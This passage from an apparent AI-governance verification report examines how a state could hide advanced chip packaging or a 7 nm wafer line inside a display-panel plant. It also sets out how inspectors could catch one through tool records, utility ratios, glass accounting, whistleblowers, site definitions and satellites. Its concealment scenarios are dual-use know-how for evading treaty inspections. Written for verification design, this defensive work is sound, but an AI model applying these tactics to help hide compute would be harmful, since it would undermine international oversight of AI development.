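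TSMC's own move to panels will take longer. It calls its method CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), and its chairman, C.C. Wei, has said that the technology and yields on the pilot line need about another year to mature. TrendForce relays a timetable with equipment and material checks in 2026, small trial runs in 2027 and mass production between late 2028 and 2029. Wang (2026) writes in *TSMC PLP timeline faces skepticism from Taiwan industry sources* that industry sources in Taiwan were sceptical of a South Korean report of mass production as early as 2027.

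| Company | Work | Format | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolux | Fan-out packaging; glass cores with TSMC | 620 × 670 mm panels | Has packaged satellite parts; chip-last production planned for late 2027 |
| AUO | Glass cores, through-glass vias, redistribution layers | Glass panels | Pilot lines approved |
| HKC | Packaging and testing | 300 mm wafers | Investment planned |
| BOE | Microdisplays | Silicon wafers | Converting part of a Beijing plant |
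| TSMC | CoPoS | 310 × 310 mm panels | Pilot line under construction |

Most AI processors still go through wafer-based packaging such as CoWoS. No display company in the table has yet shown that it can package a large AI processor with high-bandwidth memory in volume. Innolux's satellite parts are much less demanding to package, and its 2027 date is a target.

The number of such sites will probably grow anyway. 陳 cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that the market for fan-out panel-level packaging and glass substrates will grow from about $650 million in 2024 to over $8 billion in 2030. In *Taiwanese firms lead in FOPLP as overseas rivals race to catch up*, Yang (2026) expects early manufacturing scale to help determine who controls the next bottlenecks in high-end chip assembly.

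### Why packaging may concern inspectors sooner

| Step in making an AI module | Could a display company do it openly? |
|---|---|
| Building 7 nm transistors and their wiring | No, unless it also declares an advanced fab |
| Making silicon bridges | No, but a mature chip fab could supply them |
| Testing dies on the wafer | Yes; Innolux offers this |
| Building redistribution layers and glass cores | Yes; several companies are investing in this |
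| Joining processors to memory | Yes, if the new chip-last lines work |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | No; it has to buy the stacks |
| Testing finished modules | Yes; Innolux offers this |

A display company that wanted to make 7 nm transistors in secret would need immersion scanners, a rebuilt lithography bay and at least 100 experienced logic engineers. But it could package undeclared processors on a line it had built openly for ordinary customers. The dies could come from a hidden fab elsewhere, a stockpile or a declared fab whose owner had diverted some of its output.

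Packaging the hidden line's chips would take little work. At 5,000 wafers a month, the line would produce about 150,000 good dies. If each needed a package 50 mm square, an Innolux-size panel would hold 156 packages, and the whole output would fit on fewer than 1,000 panels a month, or about 32 a day. A day's panels would have a combined area smaller than one and a half sheets of Gen 10.5 glass. An inspector who checked only the total number of panels leaving a large packaging plant could easily miss them.

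Memory would be much harder to overlook. Nvidia's A100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the hidden processors needed the same number, the packaging line would use 750,000 stacks a month, or nine million a year. Only three firms make this memory, so a treaty body could compare their sales with module shipments from declared packaging plants. This check would be less reliable if the state built up its own memory industry or designed processors that needed less memory.

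An agreement could therefore require governments to declare any plant that can join large processors to high-bandwidth memory, including those that display companies own. Inspectors could check that each large processor die came from a declared fab, then compare the numbers of dies and memory stacks that entered the plant with the finished and scrapped modules. They could do this without understanding every customer's product.

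## Could a wafer line run in a display plant unnoticed?

Display companies can package chips openly, but none of them has a business that would explain a line for 7 nm transistors. A state that put such a line in a display plant would have to hide it, which would work only if seven things were all true:

1. The owner can make the shell fit for advanced wafers.
2. The plant has room to spare.
3. Wafer tools can arrive without anyone recognising them.
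4. Power, water and chemical use stay within what a display plant explains.
5. The state can gather enough specialists quietly.
6. Panel output still matches the plant's size.
7. Visitors see nothing odd.

These conditions would also have to hold for years. Fitting out the line would probably take at least a year, and an inexperienced team might need another year or two to reach a decent yield. After that, the line would produce the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s a month.

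### The building and the spare room

The first two premises are the easiest to accept. VIS has run a wafer fab in a former display plant since 2022, and most of what an advanced line needs from a building is already there or can be added without structural work. The exception is the floor under the scanners. Nobody is known to have printed 38 nm lines in a converted display plant, and strengthening the beams would take specialist contractors, who would know roughly why the floor had to be so stiff. A government could afford the work, so the floor is more likely to delay the project and leave witnesses than to stop it.

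The wafer line would take up about a tenth of the floor space in one of the largest display plants, and unused halls are common. Inspectors with accurate floor plans should notice a hall they weren't shown, but verifiers should still assume that a determined state can find a suitable building, and concentrate on what has to enter it.

### Getting the tools in

Chipmakers have already obtained equipment that suppliers were not supposed to sell them. In September 2025 the United States penalised two Chinese companies for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the SMIC subsidiaries they supplied were already on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also points out that a supplier can deliver a tool to a warehouse and the owner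 can later install it in any fab (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024).

The same analysis shows how hard it is to buy tools on a large scale unnoticed. Patel and colleagues estimate that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. They traced much of the network through company ownership and satellite photographs. The purchases continued because many of the companies were not on the Entity List. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that company-by-company controls can't keep pace with China's construction and complex corporate structures. A hidden line would need far fewer tools than that network, so its purchases would be harder to pick out by value.

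Tool records would be more useful at a display plant than at a chip fab, because a panel maker has no ordinary reason to own an immersion scanner. US guidance to exporters in the Federal Register (2024) treats it as a warning sign when a less advanced fab orders equipment it wouldn't need at its level of technology. Another warning sign is an order through a distributor that hides the real user. Patel and colleagues note that advanced wafer tools also send data back to their makers' support teams, although Chinese law restricts sharing that data abroad. They recommend repeated checks on how a tool is used, because its owner can easily change the use after installation. One existing model is the US Blue Lantern programme for defence exports, which Wasil and colleagues say checks buyers before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

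Records of new sales would not cover scanners that a state already had when the agreement began. Inspectors could count the scanners in declared fabs and compare the total with ASML's deliveries, but the count would have to be nearly exact. If a state had 300 immersion scanners, the two to four in a hidden line would be about 1% of them. Some machines might also be in storage, scrapped or stripped for parts, and inspectors would need proof of what happened to each one.

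Domestic tools are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but tracking would be much less reliable if the state made its own immersion scanners and controlled the maker's records. The premise that tools can arrive unrecognised is therefore weak if the state imports its scanners, but could be quite strong otherwise.

### Power, water and chemicals

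The hidden line's power draw of 14 to 18 megawatts and its use of water and gases would not stand out at a large display plant. A verifier would therefore learn little from total consumption, but could learn more from consumption per panel.

Utility records are most useful when compared with production figures. Suppose a plant draws 76 megawatts and gives a tenth of its panel production space to the wafer line. The remaining panel lines draw about 68 megawatts, and the wafer line brings the site's total to 82–86 megawatts. Electricity use rises by 8–14% while panel output falls by 10%, so electricity per panel rises by 20–26%. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have similarly compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to question the official growth figures.

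A plant with no hidden line can show the same rise in electricity use per panel when demand is weak. If half of its electricity use is fixed, because the fans and chillers have to keep running, cutting output to 70% raises electricity per panel by 21%. But its total use falls by 15%, while the total rises at a plant with a hidden line. A verifier would therefore need both figures and would have to check whether the plant had recently added other equipment.

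A closed plant that its owner describes as idle should need power only for lighting, security and perhaps some air handling, so a steady draw of 14 megawatts would need an explanation.

The line's materials would be more distinctive than its electricity use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes silicon wafers among the inputs an agreement could restrict. The hidden line would need 5,000 wafers a month, plus more for testing, which is less than 0.1% of what the world's 300 mm fabs can process. Such a small order would be easy to miss in world totals, but it would stand out in a supplier's records if the delivery address were a television-panel plant.

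### Gathering specialists quietly

In a country with an advanced chipmaker, the 100 to 250 experienced engineers could come from that company, and most of their colleagues might take the move for an ordinary internal transfer. But toolmakers would know some of these engineers by name. Under the US guidance, suppliers should investigate a new customer whose managers or lead process engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. They would have the same reason to investigate if an engineer known for 7 nm patterning began ordering parts for a display plant.

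The number of people who know about the line matters too. If each of N people has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 750 people know what the line makes, including technicians and operators. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it each year, the probability of at least one report is 53% in one year and 89% over three. If the chance is one in 10,000, these figures fall to 7% and 20%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't, and a state could choose staff for their loyalty or threaten their families. The result depends heavily on each person's chance of reporting, which nobody can measure in advance, so the size of the workforce alone isn't enough to predict whether the secret would last.

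An agreement could try to raise p. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that follow from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. Rewards don't help people who have no safe way to contact inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. At a partitioned plant, workers on the panel line could tell inspectors which doors they can't open, even if they don't know what is behind the wall.

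### Glass bought against panels shipped

A display plant has to buy glass and ship panels, and outsiders have records of both. Suppose that a Gen 8.5 LCD line has a known capacity of 120,000 sheets a month and makes only 55-inch panels, six to a sheet. Each panel needs glass from two sheets, one for the transistors and one for the colour filters, so the plant buys 240,000 sheets. If 95% of the panels pass inspection, it ships:

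120,000 × 6 × 0.95 = 684,000 panels a month

Now suppose that the owner diverts a tenth of the floor to wafers and panel output falls in proportion:

| Case | Sheets bought | Panels shipped | Panels per sheet bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plant at full capacity | 240,000 | 684,000 | 2.85 |
| A tenth diverted, glass orders cut | 216,000 | 615,600 | 2.85 |
| A tenth diverted, glass orders unchanged | 240,000 | 615,600 | 2.57 |

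The diversion leaves output 68,400 panels a month below capacity, or about 820,000 a year. If the owner cuts glass orders to match, the ratio of panels to glass stays normal, and a verifier can find the shortfall only by comparing output with capacity. If the owner keeps ordering the full amount so that the plant looks busy, it must store or remove 24,000 unused sheets a month, weighing about 165 tonnes.

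Comparing a plant's output with its capacity gives only weak evidence over a single month. Panel makers slow their lines when prices fall, and a 10% shortfall is unremarkable. A shortfall that lasted a year while similar plants ran full would be more suspicious. The verifier would also have to know what panel sizes the plant was cutting. Only three 65-inch panels fit on a Gen 8.5 sheet, so a plant that switched to them from 55-inch panels would ship 30% less panel area from the same glass, unless it cut smaller panels from the leftover glass.

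Output doesn't always fall in proportion to the floor area given up, either. An owner who gave up storage space might lose no output, while one who gave up a lithography bay could lose far more than a tenth of it. This check also wouldn't detect a wafer line in a hall that had always been empty, because display output wouldn't fall.

Panel customers are a useful second source. According to AUO workers cited in EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026), customers have to certify the replacement lines before the plants TSMC bought can change over. Customers therefore know which line makes their panels. A company could cover one plant's missing output with panels from another, so verifiers should match shipments to particular lines as well as to companies.

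### What a visitor would see

An inspector who could enter every hall would find the line almost at once, because wafer tools look nothing like display tools. The line could stay hidden only if visitors never entered its hall. Customers and glass suppliers visit display plants regularly, but they have little reason to see rooms unrelated to their business.

Some evidence would mean little at a chip fab but a great deal at a plant that claims to make only television panels:

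- 300 mm wafers, or the boxes that carry them
- masks about 15 cm square, when the masks for large glass are more than a metre wide
- polishing slurry, germanium gases or hafnium compounds
- service visits by engineers who work on wafer scanners
- purified-water pipes, exhaust ducts or large cables that run to a hall with no declared use

Finished wafers would be harder to detect leaving the plant. A month's output weighs only about 600 kg without its boxes, while a working Gen 8.5 line ships thousands of tonnes of television glass a year.

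An owner could refuse inspectors entry to protect commercial secrets, and that concern might be genuine. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares AI verification with earlier arms control, where the access that reassured one side could also help it spy. He argues that inspections should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn. That is difficult in a data centre, where permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. It should be much easier in an ordinary display plant, because inspectors need to know only whether any machine handles 300 mm wafers. They don't need the panel maker's recipes, customer names or yields.

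Inspectors could give a few days' notice. An immersion scanner weighs many tonnes and takes weeks to install and calibrate, so an owner could hardly remove a working line in that time. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusing a visit as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections.

### Which of the three cases is most plausible

| Premise | Refitted plant | Partitioned plant | New build |
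|---|---|---|---|
| Fit shell | After rebuilding the lithography bay | Harder, beside moving glass | Yes, by design |
| Spare room | Plenty | Only if a hall is free | Plenty |
| Unrecognised tools | Unlikely if imported | Unlikely if imported | Unlikely if imported |
| Normal utilities | No, if the plant is supposed to be idle | Plausible | Plausible |
| Quiet specialists | Uncertain | Uncertain, with more witnesses | Uncertain |
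| Matching panel output | No | Yes, if the line uses an empty hall | Yes, while production is still growing |
| Nothing odd for visitors | Only with restricted access | Only with restricted access | Only with restricted access |

A new build is the most plausible of the three, especially if it also makes panels. Its owner can put the scanners on a suitable floor, keep the two lines well apart and give the wafer line its own services. A half-empty hall would look normal for years while panel production grew. The premise about tools is the most likely to fail first. Contractors might also work out what the building is for, and an agreement that monitored the construction of large cleanrooms would give inspectors a reason to look early. A plant finished shortly before the agreement began would escape that scrutiny, so inspectors should visit the newest display plants first.

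In a partitioned display plant, the first assumption to fail is that the existing building shell would suit a wafer line. Builders would have to strengthen the floor while panel production continued nearby, and glass-handling robots would still shake the building once the line was finished. A separate empty building on the same site would avoid much of this, but an inspector could single it out more easily.

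The refitted plant has the most free space and is the easiest to rebuild, but it is the least convincing cover because it makes no panels. Its owner can't point to customers who have certified its lines or a glass supplier that still delivers to it. Calling the plant idle would explain the missing panels but not how much electricity it uses.

### Where a site begins and ends

An owner might also spread the work over neighbouring buildings with different names and legal owners, rather than keep it all inside the display building. SMIC is a real example of how this can defeat export controls. Patel and colleagues report that a bridge joins two of its fabs, and that an automated overhead track can carry wafers between them. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips and is on the Entity List. The other officially runs only older processes, so it could import many tools that the first could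 not.

For production, the two buildings can work as one fab. A wafer could cross the bridge for a step on a tool in the unrestricted building and then return. Patel and colleagues infer that the buildings share tools, but they don't document a restricted wafer crossing the bridge. Because of the bridge, an inspector who checked the buildings separately could still misjudge what either could make.

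In December 2024, just over a month after their analysis appeared, the US government added connected buildings to its warning signs for exporters. If a bridge or tunnel joins a customer's building to an advanced fab, the exporter has to treat both as one facility unless the government confirms that the customer's building makes only less advanced chips. BIS, the agency that administers US export controls, still had this rule in its guidance in 2026. However, it suspended a later warning sign, about customers with owners on the Entity List, for a year starting in November 2025. Verifiers can't rely on these checks, because the US government can suspend them by itself.

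The connected-buildings rule also leaves a gap. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, a young company not on the Entity List that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that is on the list. Without a bridge or tunnel, the two buildings would not count as connected, but a van could carry boxes of wafers between them.

The same problem could arise around a display plant. Suppose a company declares a packaging line in one building, and inspectors have the right to visit only that building. A second company owns the hall next door, which it describes as part of a display plant. An enclosed bridge between the two buildings would look normal on a display site, where glass often moves between buildings. The wafer line could be in the hall, with its tools delivered to the declared building.

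Nuclear inspectors faced this problem at Tuwaitha, a site in Iraq that they visited regularly. Iraq carried out some of its secret nuclear work there, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that under the stronger inspection rules, states also have to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones. An AI agreement could define a site as all the buildings that share a fence, a bridge, an owner or a major utility, whatever their legal names. Inspectors could then follow pipes and cables from one building to the next.

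### What satellites, records and visits can establish

Satellite images are best at showing change. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) describe how they are used in nuclear verification to plan inspections, detect changes and monitor activity. At a display plant, they could show a new exhaust system, extra cooling equipment or trucks at a supposedly closed building. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) found that even low-resolution thermal images could detect the warm roofs of large uranium-enrichment plants in operation. Those plants used much more power than a wafer line would, so the signal here would be weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres larger than about 10 megawatts. The hidden line is slightly above that, but the figure is a poor guide here because a display plant already has large cooling equipment on its roof.

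Journalists needed more than images to identify fabs in Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that linked three sites to Huawei using satellite images, information from people familiar with the matter and visits to the area. The images showed how quickly the sites had grown, and the sources connected them to Huawei. Nobody had disguised the buildings as display plants, and such a disguise would have made the images even less useful.

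| Question | Satellite images | Records | Short visit to the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plant running? | Often | Yes, from electricity use | Yes |
| Has the building changed? | Only on the outside | Partly, from plans and contracts | Yes, if inspectors have the old plans |
| Does panel output match capacity? | No | Roughly, over a year | Only at the time of the visit |
| Are there wafer tools? | Only if visible during delivery | Usually, if suppliers cooperate | Yes |
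| What do the tools make? | No | Partly | Only with samples or process data |

Inspectors can use records to choose which plants to visit, but a state may control many of those records. A visit is harder to falsify, although it covers one place on one day. Satellites can monitor every plant in a country and show which ones have changed since their last inspection, but they would probably miss a wafer line in a working display plant if used alone.

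### False alarms from lawful conversions

Display plants change hands so often that many of these warning signs will have innocent causes. *AUO sells two plants in two days* (Kuo, 2026) reports that AUO sold three factories within two days in July 2026, including its C5E plant in Kaohsiung, which the chip packager ASE bought for NT$6.3 billion ($194 million). AUO also planned to sell its Huaya plant to the server maker Quanta. When that deal collapsed, AUO found another buyer, the chip packager SPIL, in about a month, according to DIGITIMES's *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元* (2026). An analyst who had expected servers at Huaya would now see chip equipment arriving.

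From outside, a lawful conversion looks much like a refitted plant with a hidden line. In both cases, panel production stops, builders arrive, and chip equipment follows. More conversions are likely, since Kuo reports that Taiwan's panel makers are closing LCD lines of Gen 5.5 and below faster.

Suppose verifiers monitor 60 display plants. Five start lawful chip work in a given year, and one contains a hidden wafer line. A test that detects any chip equipment flags all six. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 54 plants, it raises about nine alarms, only one of which is for the hidden line. If owners have to declare lawful chip work in advance, inspectors can check those five plants during routine visits, leaving about four unexplained alarms. Inspectors would still have to look for immersion scanners at the declared plants, since a packaging business could also be a cover.

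False alarms matter more if an agreement limits the number of challenge inspections. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. One visit to each of the plants that AUO sold in those two days would have used up an annual limit of three. Daley argues that technical evidence can't settle the number, because governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. They could make the limit less restrictive for display plants by not counting routine visits to declared conversions and saving challenge inspections for unexplained wafer tools.
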